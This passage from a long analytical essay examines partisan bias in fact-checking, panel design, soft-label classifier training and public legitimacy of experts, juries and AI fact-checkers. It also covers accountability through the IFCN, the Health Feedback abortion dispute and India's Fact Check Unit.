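Greene and colleagues counted checks of politicians. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) instead searched for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 midterm elections. Fact-checkers had covered 59 of the 113 right-leaning rumours (52%) and 4 of the 19 left-leaning ones (21%).

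The gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for the type of claim each rumour made. Fact-checkers covered all 9 rumours about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to voting. Official counts can refute a statistical claim, but one person's account of trouble at a polling station is harder to test. If fact-checkers had favoured statistical claims because the right made them, adjusting for the type of claim would hide that bias, but ease of checking is the simpler explanation. There were also so few left-leaning rumours that six more fact-checks would have closed the gap.

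*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes had checked since 2008. False statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention a Democrat and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican. A statement that mentions a politician often attacks that politician, so these figures don't necessarily show harshness towards Democrats. One false statement, for example, accused John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, of rigging polls. Because the data contain only checked statements, they can't show whether people spread more falsehoods about Democrats or fact-checkers were keener to debunk them.

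Better evidence that leanings affect selection comes from France. In *Both Judge and Party?*, Louis-Sidois compared the articles that the country's six main general-interest fact-checkers had published up to July 2021. French fact-checkers commit themselves to non-partisanship, but each of the six belongs to a media outlet, and they were less likely to check people and organisations on their outlet's political side. The comparison avoids much of the difficulty in the example of groups A and B because all six faced the same politicians. If one party had said more false things, all six should have checked it more.

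Evidence of bias in judgment is weaker. Greene and colleagues did not test whether PolitiFact rated similar statements differently depending on party. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) point out that studies conflict on whether fact-checkers reach the same verdicts, but one researcher did find consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 elections. Such consistency makes individual whim a less likely explanation, but fact-checkers may also agree because they share a leaning.

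The evidence of partisan bias is more direct for laypeople than for professional fact-checkers. Resnick and colleagues found that searching for evidence or reviewing it reduced partisan bias in crowdworkers' judgments, so politics must have influenced the verdicts of those who only read the articles. Professionals may be less affected because they routinely research claims, but the political sympathies of American fact-checkers are better documented than any effect on their verdicts.

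### When the dispute is about "misleading"

Reviewers' political leanings can affect a label more when the facts aren't in dispute. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that "misleading" depends on which omitted facts someone considers important, and therefore on that person's values. In one of its examples, a user writes that COVID-19 was no worse than the flu for them. The statement may be true, but a reviewer worried about public health could call it misleading because many other people got much sicker.

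The paper's strongest example is the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory. Experts and journalists called it a fringe conspiracy theory, and some platforms restricted discussion of it, but the origin of the virus is now an open question. A panel with more varied members might have hesitated to call the theory false. A category for unproven claims would also have helped, but Meta's six ratings don't include one.

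This argument works well against labels on opinions and unsettled questions. It works less well against labelling a chart that omits the one year that would reverse its trend, since people with quite different values can see that the chart is deceptive. The Cato paper itself accepts that people can distinguish entirely misleading content from content that omits minor details. Cases between these two are harder to judge.

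*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of known misinformation that churches had to close during the COVID-19 lockdown while mosques stayed open, and a post that says only that churches had to close. A reviewer who knows that the false part was about mosques could clear the post, while another could treat it as a repetition of the rumour. Reviewers' politics might influence which reading seems natural, but so might a vague instruction, and a clearer rule would fix only the second problem.

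Reviewers who agree on an article's category may still disagree about what a platform should do with it. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) asked a politically balanced panel of laypeople whether platforms should remove, demote or add a warning to each of 368 news articles. The panel reached no consensus on many of them, so its political balance revealed disagreement without resolving it.

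### Profession, expertise and local knowledge

Studies of professional background mostly find differences of opinion. For *On the same page?*, Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026) surveyed 92 people who work on disinformation in Europe: 47 academics, 29 fact-checkers and 16 journalists. Ninety percent expected AI-generated disinformation to confuse people about what is real. On a seven-point scale, fact-checkers rated their own competence at 6.05, academics at 5.27 and journalists at 5.10.

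The professions also worried about different things. Journalists were the most likely to expect that people would stop believing anything they see. Fact-checkers placed more responsibility on platforms than academics did, and academics placed more on news users. These views could influence which cases a panel treats as urgent, but the survey's respondents did not judge any claims. The researchers recruited them through an EU-backed network and personal contacts, so the survey may understate how much the professions differ outside this group.

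In the 2024 experiment on AI advice, journalists working alone were more accurate than crowdworkers. This suggests that professionals and laypeople reach different verdicts, but it doesn't show whether an academic and a fact-checker would label the same post differently.

Subject expertise probably improves verdicts within the expert's field, but how much is unclear. Cook and colleagues point to a dataset of scientific claims whose annotators reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a dataset of general claims, and attribute the difference partly to the use of domain experts. But the datasets contain different claims and used different versions of kappa, so comparing the figures doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the specialists in the *DeepFact* study made many mistakes in their own fields. A clearer test would have specialists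 from inside and outside the field judge the same claims.

The evidence on language concerns how reviewers work. WITNESS's forensic experts had to rely on software when they didn't know the local language, but nobody has measured how many of their conclusions a local speaker would have changed. Geography does seem to affect which politicians get checked. In an exploratory analysis, Greene and colleagues found that having a PolitiFact office in a congressional leader's state was associated with 0.25 more checks of that leader a year. Members from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming received no checks in four years. A falsehood from a politician in one of those states could go unchecked because no reviewer was paying attention.

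### Can a different membership fix the bias?

None of these studies randomly varied the membership of a professional panel, so the case for each remedy rests on indirect evidence.

The most popular proposal for reducing bias is to balance the panel politically. Small lay juries with equal numbers from each party can match an individual fact-checker, at least on some sets of articles. Balance also makes it harder for one party to dismiss the result. But it can turn a factual question into a party vote. Suppose three Democrats and three Republicans rate a plainly false claim on a seven-point scale of truthfulness, and the Democrats give it an average of 2 and the Republicans an average of 6. The combined average is 4, which suggests that the claim is half true. If the panel members instead vote true or false along party lines, they will split three to three.

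A panel split evenly between two parties could require a majority of each party's reviewers before it labels a claim False. Neither party could then impose a label alone, but either could block one. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel has three reviewers from each party and a false claim flatters one party. Each reviewer from the other party recognises the claim as false 90% of the time, and each from the flattered party does so 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the panel will label about 63% of such claims False. If loyalty lowers the flattered party's rate to 30%, the panel will label only about 21%.

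Balance therefore works best when members from both sides respond to evidence. An organisation can check this by recording each half's verdicts separately. When the halves differ widely, it should look for more evidence instead of publishing the average. It can also require everyone to search for evidence before voting, since crowdworkers in Resnick and colleagues' study became less partisan when they did so, without any change in who took part. In countries with many parties, or where religion or region divides people more than party does, organisers must first decide which groups to balance.

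Random assignment stops reviewers from choosing their own claims, but it doesn't correct a skewed pool. If 80% of a large pool leans the same way, a random panel of three will have a majority from that side about 90% of the time. Random assignment mainly helps by making bias easier to measure. When reviewers receive similar mixes of claims, someone who rates one party's claims False much more often than colleagues do will stand out. Comparing reviewers this way still won't reveal a leaning they all share.

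Rotation, which replaces members after a fixed term, can stop a small group from turning its habits into policy, though new members drawn from the same pool will tend to have the same leanings. It also removes people just as they have become experienced. A public record of past decisions, like the earlier rulings that PolitiFact's editors consulted, would help newcomers apply the rules consistently.

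Local members can recognise irony, dialect and the significance of a place name, and they may notice claims that never reach a national newsroom. They may also have a stake in the dispute or fear retaliation from a local politician, so a panel needs rules on conflicts of interest. A sensible arrangement is to have a local member explain the language and context in writing, and have a panel that includes people from elsewhere decide the label. The members from elsewhere can then question the explanation without knowing the area themselves.

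Even a panel with an ideal membership can't correct bias in the selection of claims it receives. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers add claims from a random sample of politicians, chosen to represent different states and levels of seniority. They also recommend that fact-checkers document which statements they considered and how they decided that a statement was checkable. Critics could then examine the claims that fact-checkers chose not to check, which don't appear in a list of published verdicts.

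### How bias enters the next classifier

Developers often train classifiers on past fact-checks, so the claims a panel chooses to check can influence which claims the software finds later. Among the 2022 election rumours, for example, right-leaning rumours made up 84% of the full list but 94% of those that fact-checkers covered. A training set built from the covered rumours would include every rumour about improbable results but fewer than one in five about obstacles to voting. If the developer treated unchecked posts as accurate, the training data would include the other 26 rumours about obstacles to voting as examples of accurate claims.

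A classifier trained on claims that reviewers selected would be likely to flag more claims like them. Reviewers would check those claims, and their verdicts would become more training data of the same kind. Wack and colleagues warn that research based only on checked claims probably exaggerates partisan differences, and a classifier could learn the same exaggeration. Random samples of unflagged posts, which help find the classifier's misses, would also give it examples that reviewers had not selected.

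Developers also lose information when they keep only the majority's label. In the study of 207 articles, nearly half of the fact-checkers' majority verdicts were two-to-one splits, which a file of majority labels would not distinguish from unanimous verdicts.

*Soft labels* keep some of the doubt by recording a probability instead of a single category. Cook and colleagues tested them on social media posts about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Six computer science students shared the labelling, with one or two of them judging each post, and rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 5. With two possible labels, the researchers calculated the probability as

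0.5 + 0.5 × (confidence − 1) ÷ 4.

A student who chose "misinformation" with a confidence of 3 gave it a probability of 75%. When two students labelled the same post, the researchers averaged their probabilities.

Soft labels alone didn't make the two models more accurate at sorting posts. One model's F1 score was 0.691 with soft labels and 0.699 with single labels, and the other's was 0.730 with soft labels and 0.738 with single labels. But the models' confidence matched their accuracy better with soft labels, and for one of them the average mismatch fell from 0.151 to 0.071. These confidence scores can then be used to send uncertain posts to human reviewers.

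The highest F1 scores, 0.740 and 0.756, came from combining soft labels with extra weight for more reliable students. Cook and colleagues measured reliability by how often a student agreed with the others and with their own earlier answers. This is a sensible way to reduce the effect of carelessness, but it also gives less weight to a student who often disagrees with the group and is right. The gains were small compared with the variation between test runs. The researchers tested the models only on posts where two students had confidently agreed, so the experiment can't show whether the models handled disputed posts better.

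Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed a different way to preserve dissent, called *jury learning*. Their model predicts how each annotator would rate an item, instead of predicting one answer for everyone. The modeller then specifies whose judgments count by setting the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit that composition, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. The modeller can change the composition and see whether the verdict changes.

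The researchers tested jury learning on toxic comments, not on disinformation. There is a good case for giving the people a comment targets a say in whether it is toxic, but whether a minister spoke certain words doesn't depend on who judges the question. If a modeller chose jurors by political party to decide a factual claim, that choice could determine the verdict. The method might be more useful for ambiguous categories such as Missing Context, because it could show which groups consider an omission important. Its results would still depend on how well past ratings predict people's views of new claims, and simulated jurors can't contact a source or look for the original footage.

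## Whom does the public accept as a judge?

People may deny that a panel has any right to label their posts even if it is accurate and even-handed. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. Two American experiments have compared the perceived legitimacy of different possible judges of online content. In both, people accepted experts more readily than ordinary lay juries or algorithms. But in the first, agreeing with a decision mattered far more than who had made it, and in the second, people accepted large, well-qualified juries about as readily as small expert panels.

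### Why ask people who disagree?

Perceived legitimacy is separate from accuracy. A panel could get 95% of its labels right while half the country regards it as a partisan censor, and a popular panel could often be wrong. Perceived legitimacy is also separate from moral or legal justification, which concerns whether a panel ought to have its power. Surveys can't establish that justification, because a majority might accept a panel that suppresses a minority's true claims.

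Acceptance still has practical value, because people comply more readily with unpopular decisions from an institution they consider legitimate. Pan and colleagues give the example of *Bush v. Gore*, in which the US Supreme Court in effect decided the 2000 presidential election. Compliance was quick, and the court's standing did not measurably fall.

People who agree with a label have little reason to question the panel's right to apply it, and they may praise the panel only because they like the verdict. The political scientist James Gibson, who studies the legitimacy of courts, therefore treats disagreement as the test of legitimacy. Someone who thinks a label is wrong but still wants the same panel to decide the next case accepts the panel as a judge.

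In both experiments, the researchers adapted Gibson's measure. They asked people whether they were satisfied with how the decision-maker handled the case, trusted it, thought it could be fair, wanted the platform to use it and believed it should have the authority to decide. Answers to the five questions were correlated, so the researchers combined them into one score. Only the last two questions directly concern the right to decide, so a high score may partly reflect general goodwill.

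### An experiment with 93 Facebook users

Pan and colleagues analysed answers from 93 American Facebook users recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw four decisions about posts, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users. Everyone rated all four (a *within-subjects* design), so a generally suspicious person could not lower one process's ratings more than the others'.

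The researchers chose nine real posts, nearly all because they had divided opinion in an earlier survey. For each decision, they randomly selected both the post and whether the decision-maker had removed it or left it up. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented. Three of the posts concerned misinformation and the other six concerned hate speech or incitement to violence, so the results are only partly about judging truth.

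The researchers expected the jury to score highest because Americans broadly support juries in court. Instead, the expert panel scored about 1.7 points more than the jury and 1.8 more than the algorithm, on a scale spanning 20 points. Its one-point lead over the contractor could be due to chance, as could the differences among the jury, the algorithm and the contractor.

Agreement with the outcome had a much larger effect. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement added about 1.9 points, as much as replacing the algorithm with experts. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement added about 7.4 points. Someone who completely agreed with an algorithm's decision would therefore tend to rate the algorithm more than five points above an expert panel whose decision they completely disagreed with. One of the five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision, so some effect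 of agreement was almost inevitable, but analyzing each question separately gave consistent results.

Agreement mattered about equally for all four processes. The experts started with a modest advantage, but disagreement seems to have hurt them as much as it hurt the others. With 93 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in this effect.

About half of participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial process, yet a third chose it as the least trustworthy, often because they doubted that it could understand context. Three in ten worried that jurors would impose their own views, and a quarter wanted stricter vetting of jurors. A quarter praised the experts' training. A quarter expected contractors to carry out Facebook's agenda and biases, and 16% worried that the algorithm could be programmed with such biases, but only 2% had similar concerns about the experts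 or the jury. Yet only 8% of the participants who considered the expert panel the most impartial gave its independence as a reason. Using outside fact-checkers may therefore remove one objection without winning much trust, although participants had read only a brief description of each process and may have taken the experts' independence for granted.

### Nine possible judges and 3,000 Americans

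Martel and colleagues removed the effect of agreement by telling every participant to suppose they disagreed with the decision. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 Americans for the study in July and August 2023, using quotas to make the sample nationally representative. Participants considered who should decide whether content on a platform such as Facebook deserved the label "harmfully misleading". They assumed that jury members would receive background information and could search for more.

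Each participant rated 20 possible decision-makers on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral. Domain experts, such as health professionals for a medical claim, averaged 4.17 when they judged without discussion. The table compares eight other decision-makers with these experts. The lay juries in the table had three members, no knowledge test and no discussion.

| Decision-maker | Difference from domain experts |
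| --- | --- |
| Professional fact-checkers | −0.04 |
| Professional journalists | −0.45 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | −0.56 |
| Lay jury from a nationally representative pool | −0.73 |
| Lay jury of the platform's users | −1.02 |
| Computer algorithm | −1.20 |
| Head of the social media company | −1.39 |
| Coin flip | −1.39 |

The gap between domain experts and fact-checkers was small enough to be due to chance. The head of the company (the survey's example was Mark Zuckerberg) scored no better than a coin flip. Even domain experts scored barely above neutral, but low scores are expected because respondents had to imagine that the decision went against them.

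This ranking also helps explain why juries did poorly in the 2022 experiment. Pan and colleagues tested a jury of Facebook users, and a jury of platform users was the least acceptable of the three lay juries in this ranking. A politically balanced jury might have come closer to the experts.

Martel and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the lay juries:

- **Size.** Juries of 30 had more legitimacy than juries of three, but increasing the number to 3,000 brought no further gain.
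- **Qualifications.** All three kinds of jury gained when members had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning.
- **Discussion.** Letting members talk to each other helped most juries. It added 0.16 for domain experts and about half as much for journalists, but almost nothing for a basic politically balanced jury. Perhaps people expected its members to argue along party lines.

The gains from larger size, a knowledge test and discussion were largely additive. With 30 members and both other features, the nationally representative jury's average rating rose from about 3.4 to 4.21, and the politically balanced jury's rose from 3.6 to 4.15. Both matched domain experts who did not discuss the content. Experts who did discuss it averaged about 4.33, slightly more than either jury. But when participants chose between pairs of decision-makers, they picked these experts 66% of the time and the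 two juries 68% and 67% of the time, so any remaining difference was small.

The features that people value don't necessarily improve verdicts. Selecting for knowledge did little to improve the judgments of Allen and colleagues' larger crowds, and the evidence on whether discussion helps is mixed. A platform that designed its jury from this survey alone could pay for tests and meetings that reassure the public without changing the labels.

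### Republicans, Democrats and experts

Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did, but when lay juries had no added features, Republicans still rated domain experts and fact-checkers as the two most acceptable options.

Republicans rated the best version of a jury, a large and qualified one that discussed the content, above the best version of an expert panel, which also discussed it. Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two almost equally, at 4.01 for the jury and 3.98 for the experts. Because Republicans and Democrats gave lay juries similar ratings, a well-designed jury might win more even acceptance across the parties than an expert panel, though it would disappoint Democrats.

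Martel and colleagues argue that Republicans object to who the experts are, not to expertise itself. The knowledge test supports this, since it raised most juries' legitimacy among Republicans as well as Democrats. However, the researchers found no evidence that the test helped the politically balanced jury among Republicans. If they are right, a platform would gain little by advertising its fact-checkers' credentials to conservatives and more by changing whom it recruits.

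They also question whether Meta's decision to drop American fact-checkers reflected the wishes of even its right-leaning users. Republicans in their survey rated fact-checkers above any basic jury, which gives some grounds for doubt. But Meta replaced the fact-checkers with crowd notes, which the survey didn't test, and did so 17 months after the survey ended.

### The expert panels nobody tested

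Every expert panel in the survey had three members, so the finding that a jury can match experts comes from comparing 30 tested laypeople with three professionals. If people had more confidence in 30 jurors than in three, they might also prefer nine fact-checkers to three, but the experiment can't show this. It also didn't include a panel of experts chosen from both political sides. Such a panel would be a more direct response than a bigger one to the complaint about who the experts are.

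Research on fact-checkers and newsrooms suggests that political balance would help a panel earn public trust. In *Adversarial collaboration among fact-checkers*, Lukumon, Byrd and Strickland concluded that people preferred politically mixed groups of fact-checkers to one-sided ones and trusted them more. *A newsroom’s political makeup affects public trust, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which people trusted newsrooms more if they saw them as politically balanced, or knew nothing about the staff's politics, than if one party dominated. The newsroom result suggests that publishing reviewers' affiliations could reduce trust if the panel isn't balanced.

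The survey's other weakness is that participants only imagined disagreeing with a decision and never saw one. People may react more angrily when a panel labels a particular post that they believe. Pan and colleagues did show concrete decisions, but only one from each process, so neither experiment shows whether people would still accept a process after a long series of decisions they dislike.

### Believing a warning from the other side

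People can believe a warning without accepting that its author should have power over what others see. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested belief with 110 American liberals and 106 conservatives. Participants rated the accuracy of six real and six false headlines on a seven-point scale. Half of each set favoured liberals and half conservatives.

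One group saw no warnings. A second saw warnings on the false headlines from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which the researchers described as leaning liberal and often labelling conservative politicians' statements false. A third saw identically worded warnings on the same headlines from a "Red Fact-Checker", described as having the opposite leaning.

Without a warning, people rated the accuracy of false headlines that suited their politics at 4.24 on average. With a warning, the average fell to 2.64 when the fact-checker shared their politics and 2.81 when it didn't, and the gap between those two figures could easily be chance. Ratings of real headlines did not change significantly. Conservatives were particularly sceptical of false pro-liberal headlines when the liberal fact-checker rejected them, possibly because a source seems more credible when it criticises its own side. Each of these groups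 had fewer than 40 people, so this result needs repeating.

The experiment's design favored the fact-checkers. They flagged only false headlines, three from each side, whatever their supposed bias. Participants were told that a fact-checker was partisan but saw it act impartially. A fact-checker that ignored one party's falsehoods might have been less persuasive.

These findings are compatible with Republicans' lower ratings of experts. Lee and colleagues asked whether a headline was accurate, and a warning about it can be useful evidence even from a source with known leanings. Martel and colleagues asked who should have authority, and had participants imagine that they disputed the decision. A conservative could, without contradiction, believe a liberal fact-checker's warning about a headline and object to letting that fact-checker decide labels for everyone.

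### Trust in AI and human fact-checkers

A Penn State experiment seems at first to conflict with the low rating for algorithms. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 291 American adults to see fact-checks from either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Each fact-check cited contradictory evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no reason. Each participant saw only one combination of source and explanation.

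People trusted the AI fact-checker about as much as the human ones, according to the university's account, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026). Participants who thought algorithms were objective and precise trusted the AI more, and those who thought it lacked human judgment trusted it less, so the two effects appear to have cancelled out. Participants considered AI better at spotting telltale language and humans better at corroborating evidence from several sources.

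People understood explanations based on evidence better than explanations based on wording, but the evidence-based ones also made them more likely to think about the AI's lack of human judgment. A platform that uses evidence to explain its AI's decisions may therefore remind users why they wanted a person to decide. The experiment had about 145 people for each source, so it could have missed a small difference in trust.

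Several differences could explain why the algorithm did so much worse in Martel and colleagues' survey. Their participants rated it alongside panels of people and so could compare them, while each Penn State participant saw only one source. The survey described it only as "a computer algorithm", whereas two-thirds of the Penn State participants received reasons for the verdict. Survey participants also had to suppose that the algorithm had reached a verdict they thought was wrong. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023 as people have become more used to AI systems, but no study has repeated the questions.

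Explaining how fact-checkers work may help the public accept a judge, whoever that judge is. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports an online experiment with 526 people in which crediting a fact-check to AI made it no more effective than crediting it to a human. Information about the fact-checking process, though, narrowed the gap between political groups in how credible they found the fact-checker. People may find a fact-checker credible without accepting its right to decide, but describing the process costs far less than a 30-person jury.

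### Outside the United States

The best evidence from another country is about whether people think better of a fact-checker when they like its verdict. During Argentina's 2021 midterm election, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2025), in *The fact-checking dilemma*, showed 5,757 people real tweets about the number of COVID-19 cases, followed by fact-checks that correctly confirmed or refuted them. When the verdict suited people's views, they rated the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado more highly for quality and saw it as politically closer to themselves. Pan and colleagues found a similar effect of agreement, but the Argentine study used a real organisation and a much larger sample. A high quality rating does not show that people accept Chequeado's authority, however, and the study did not compare Chequeado with a jury or an algorithm.

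Larger international surveys cover responsibility for online content in general. Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports that between 51% and 70% of people in the countries it covered wanted platforms to have more responsibility than governments for content policies. A survey of over 13,500 people in ten countries by the Technical University of Munich and the University of Oxford found no clear international view on who should be responsible for a balanced online environment, according to heise online's *Social media*. Only 17% of Germans assigned that task to citizens, which suggests that lay juries may have little support there, although the question did not mention them.

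A preference for platforms over governments is compatible with the very low rating Americans gave the head of a platform. People may want the company to organise and pay for moderation but want somebody else to judge the content. The surveys can't show whom people would choose, because panels of experts or laypeople weren't among the options.

No one appears to have run an equivalent of Martel and colleagues' experiment in India, the European Union or Latin America, where Meta still uses fact-checkers, and the American ranking may not hold there. A nationally representative jury could seem threatening to a religious minority, and people who distrust their government may distrust any expert paid by the state. The American experiments also do not separately examine people whose own posts have been labeled, although these people have the most reason to reject the panel.

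## Who answers for a panel's decisions?

Someone whose accurate post is mislabelled may find that nobody accepts responsibility. In a hypothetical case, a local newspaper posts a genuine recording of a mayor discussing a contract. A detector scores the recording as probably synthetic, and two of three reviewers at a fact-checking organisation vote to rate it Altered. The platform, which pays the organisation, adds the label to 3,000 copies and shows them to fewer users.

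| Who took part | Part in the mistake | Likely excuse | Record that would test the excuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detector's developer | Its tool misread a compressed recording | The score was only a flag, and reviewers should have checked it | The score, the tool's version and any warnings that came with it |
| The two reviewers | They accepted the score | The tool misled them, and they had only ten minutes | The files they opened, their votes and the time they had |
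| Their organisation | It published the rating without calling the newspaper | It followed the majority of a qualified panel | The written reasons and the editor's approval |
| The platform | It copied the label and cut the posts' reach | An independent fact-checker chose the rating | The log of matched posts and penalties |
| The funder (here, the platform again) | It paid for fast verdicts | It never interferes in individual cases | The contract, including any targets and the grounds for ending it |

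Several of these excuses can be true at once. The developer may have warned that the tool does badly on compressed audio, and the organisation may never have passed the warning on. The reviewers may have been both careless and short of time.

The newspaper mainly needs someone to repair the damage, whoever caused it. In Meta's programme, only the fact-checker can change the rating, and only Meta can restore a post's reach, so a poster needs both to act. A better rule would make the platform answer to the poster, since it imposed the penalty, and settle the blame with its suppliers afterwards. Platforms would probably resist this because they could no longer defend themselves by saying that someone else made the judgment.

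### What a decision record should contain

An auditor can trace a mistake only if the panel recorded its work at the time. A useful record would include:

- the evidence that each reviewer opened, with saved copies, because posts and web pages disappear;
- the detector's name, version and score, and when each reviewer saw the score;
- each reviewer's vote before and after any discussion;
- the reasons for the label, and the reasons of anyone who disagreed;
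- the interests that reviewers declared, and what the organisation did about them;
- every later correction, with its date and the number of copies it reached.

These details can point to different failures behind the same wrong label. If all three reviewers first thought the mayor's recording was authentic and two changed their minds after seeing the score, automation bias is the likely cause. If the dissenting reviewer had the newspaper's original file and the other two never opened it, the panel needs a better way to share evidence. If the panel judged a doctored version and the software matched it to the genuine one, the reviewers made no mistake.

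Ten minutes of record-keeping on each of 500 claims would take about 83 hours. But software can log scores, files and votes automatically, so reviewers would only have to write their reasons. Reviewers may also write less frankly if they expect a hostile reader. An organisation could reduce that problem by publishing the reasons, the vote count, the declared interests and the corrections, and keeping the rest for an auditor. Readers would learn more from the vote count alone than they did from RMIT ABC Fact Check and FactCheck.org.

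### Who checks the fact-checkers?

Most fact-checking organisations that work with platforms answer to a professional network. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) introduced its Code of Principles in 2016, and the code had 77 signatories by September 2019. An IFCN assessor checks every year whether signatories follow its rules on non-partisanship, corrections and transparency, according to Lead Stories' *Code of Principles*, the fact-checking site's explanation of how it meets the network's requirements.

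Lead Stories sends complaints about breaches of the code to the IFCN but handles appeals against its fact-checks itself. This matters to someone whose content was wrongly labeled, because a fact-checker can follow the code and still reach a false conclusion.

When the IFCN opened an investigation in 2019, it planned to send the accused organisation a questionnaire and have its own staff and Advisory Board review the answers. They could request corrections, and an organisation that refused could face suspension (IFCN, 2019). Because Meta relies on IFCN certification, suspension could also threaten a fact-checker's income from Meta's programme. That gives the network real power, but it may hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty for anything short of serious misconduct.

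The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has a separate code on independence, transparency and journalistic quality. The network had more than 60 verified members in March 2026, according to EFCSN (2026). An organisation can sign both codes, as Lead Stories has.

Assessment by peers is useful because people who know the work can recognise a weak source or a careless method. But a professional network has an interest in its members' success. In the same statement that gave its membership, the EFCSN urged Meta to keep working with professional fact-checkers, and a publicised failure by a member could weaken that campaign. This is a good reason to involve people from outside the profession, though it doesn't show that the network's assessments are lenient.

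Assessors could also test accuracy by giving fact-checkers in another country a random sample of past claims, without the original verdicts. Some disagreement would be normal, but a high rate for one organisation would be a reason to look more closely.

### The Health Feedback dispute

A dispute about abortion tested how the IFCN would respond when a member's reviewers had undeclared interests. In August 2019, Health Feedback, part of the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, rated as inaccurate the claim that "abortion is never medically necessary". Lila Rose, founder and president of the American anti-abortion group Live Action, had made the claim in a speech she posted on Facebook.

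Facebook then reduced the distribution of links to the group's website and of posts on Rose's page, according to Live Action News, the group's outlet. The outlet objected that two people Health Feedback had consulted, Robyn Schickler and Daniel Grossman, performed abortions. Media reports also linked them to advocacy groups. Four US senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg, and Facebook temporarily lifted restrictions on the group's and Rose's pages while the IFCN investigated, Live Action News reported. Posters without support from senators might wait longer for Facebook to lift restrictions.

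The investigation upheld the fact-check. The IFCN concluded that the claim about abortion was false, that Health Feedback had relied on publicly available scientific evidence, and that its choice of claim showed no systemic bias. But it found that Health Feedback had fallen short of IFCN standards by not telling readers that two people who had reviewed the evidence held positions in advocacy organisations, and by not making clear that these reviewers had not written the article.

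The consequences were mild. The network told Science Feedback of the failing and announced no suspension. It had been reviewing its code since April and promised to use that review to address some of the issues the case raised. A new version of the code was due to go to signatories before the end of the year.

The IFCN's finding implies that advocates may help with a fact-check as long as readers know about their role. Grossman argued publicly that providing abortions did not make him biased. He had a point, since a panel that excluded everyone who performs a medical procedure would lose many of the people who understand it best. Holding a position in an advocacy organisation is different, because it commits a person to one side of a policy dispute. The same would be true of a doctor with a post in an anti-abortion group.

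Disclosure alone leaves readers to judge how much a reviewer's interest matters. A stricter rule would let advocates supply evidence but leave the decision to specialists who are not advocates. During the dispute, Health Feedback instead added a statement from another reviewer, Alexis Shub. Live Action News objected that Shub had also performed abortions. Even a sound opinion is unlikely to reassure critics when the new reviewer has the background they object to.

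The investigation had a similar problem. The IFCN appointed Sarphan Uzunoglu, an assistant professor of multimedia journalism, and stressed that he had never advocated for either side of the abortion debate. This made him credible as a neutral investigator, but his field was not medicine, so he was better placed to judge whether Health Feedback had followed its method than whether it had weighed the medical evidence correctly.

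Uzunoglu also looked at Science Feedback's ten latest fact-checks for bias in which claims it chose. Ten is too few to reveal anything except extreme bias. A fact-checker equally likely to pick a claim from either of two political sides would still split ten checks seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time.

The case was at least public. In a comment under the findings, a reader wrote that the IFCN's director had said an assessor screens complaints and decides which go to the board. The reader objected that the IFCN had stayed silent about complaints against PolitiFact. This is one critic's account, but the IFCN could meet the objection without publicising groundless accusations if it published a yearly count of complaints received, rejected and upheld.

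### Platform money and government appointments

A funder can influence a panel without intervening in its verdicts. A fact-checker that depends on Meta's money, for example, may avoid a quarrel with the company even if Meta never asks for anything. The conflict of interest is most direct when the claim under review is about Meta.

India's government tried to create a body that would have faced this conflict in every case. An April 2023 rule let the central government set up a Fact Check Unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" online information about the government's own business. According to Business Standard's *SC to hear Centre's plea against HC order striking down IT rules*, a platform such as Facebook or X had to remove any post the unit flagged or risk losing *safe harbour*, the legal protection from liability for what users post. The platform could in theory refuse, but few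 would risk that protection over one user's post.

The government placed the unit under its Press Information Bureau in March 2024, according to Millennium Post's *SC urges balance while government says IT Rules not meant to curb* (2026). This would have made the unit part of the government's own press office, but the Supreme Court suspended the plan on 21 March, according to *Deepfakes in India*, an article from NeGD, the government's e-governance division.

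The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others had already challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. In January 2024, Justice Gautam Patel found the rule unconstitutional and Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it, according to NewsX. A third judge, AS Chandurkar, agreed with Patel on 20 September, and the court formally struck down the rule six days later.

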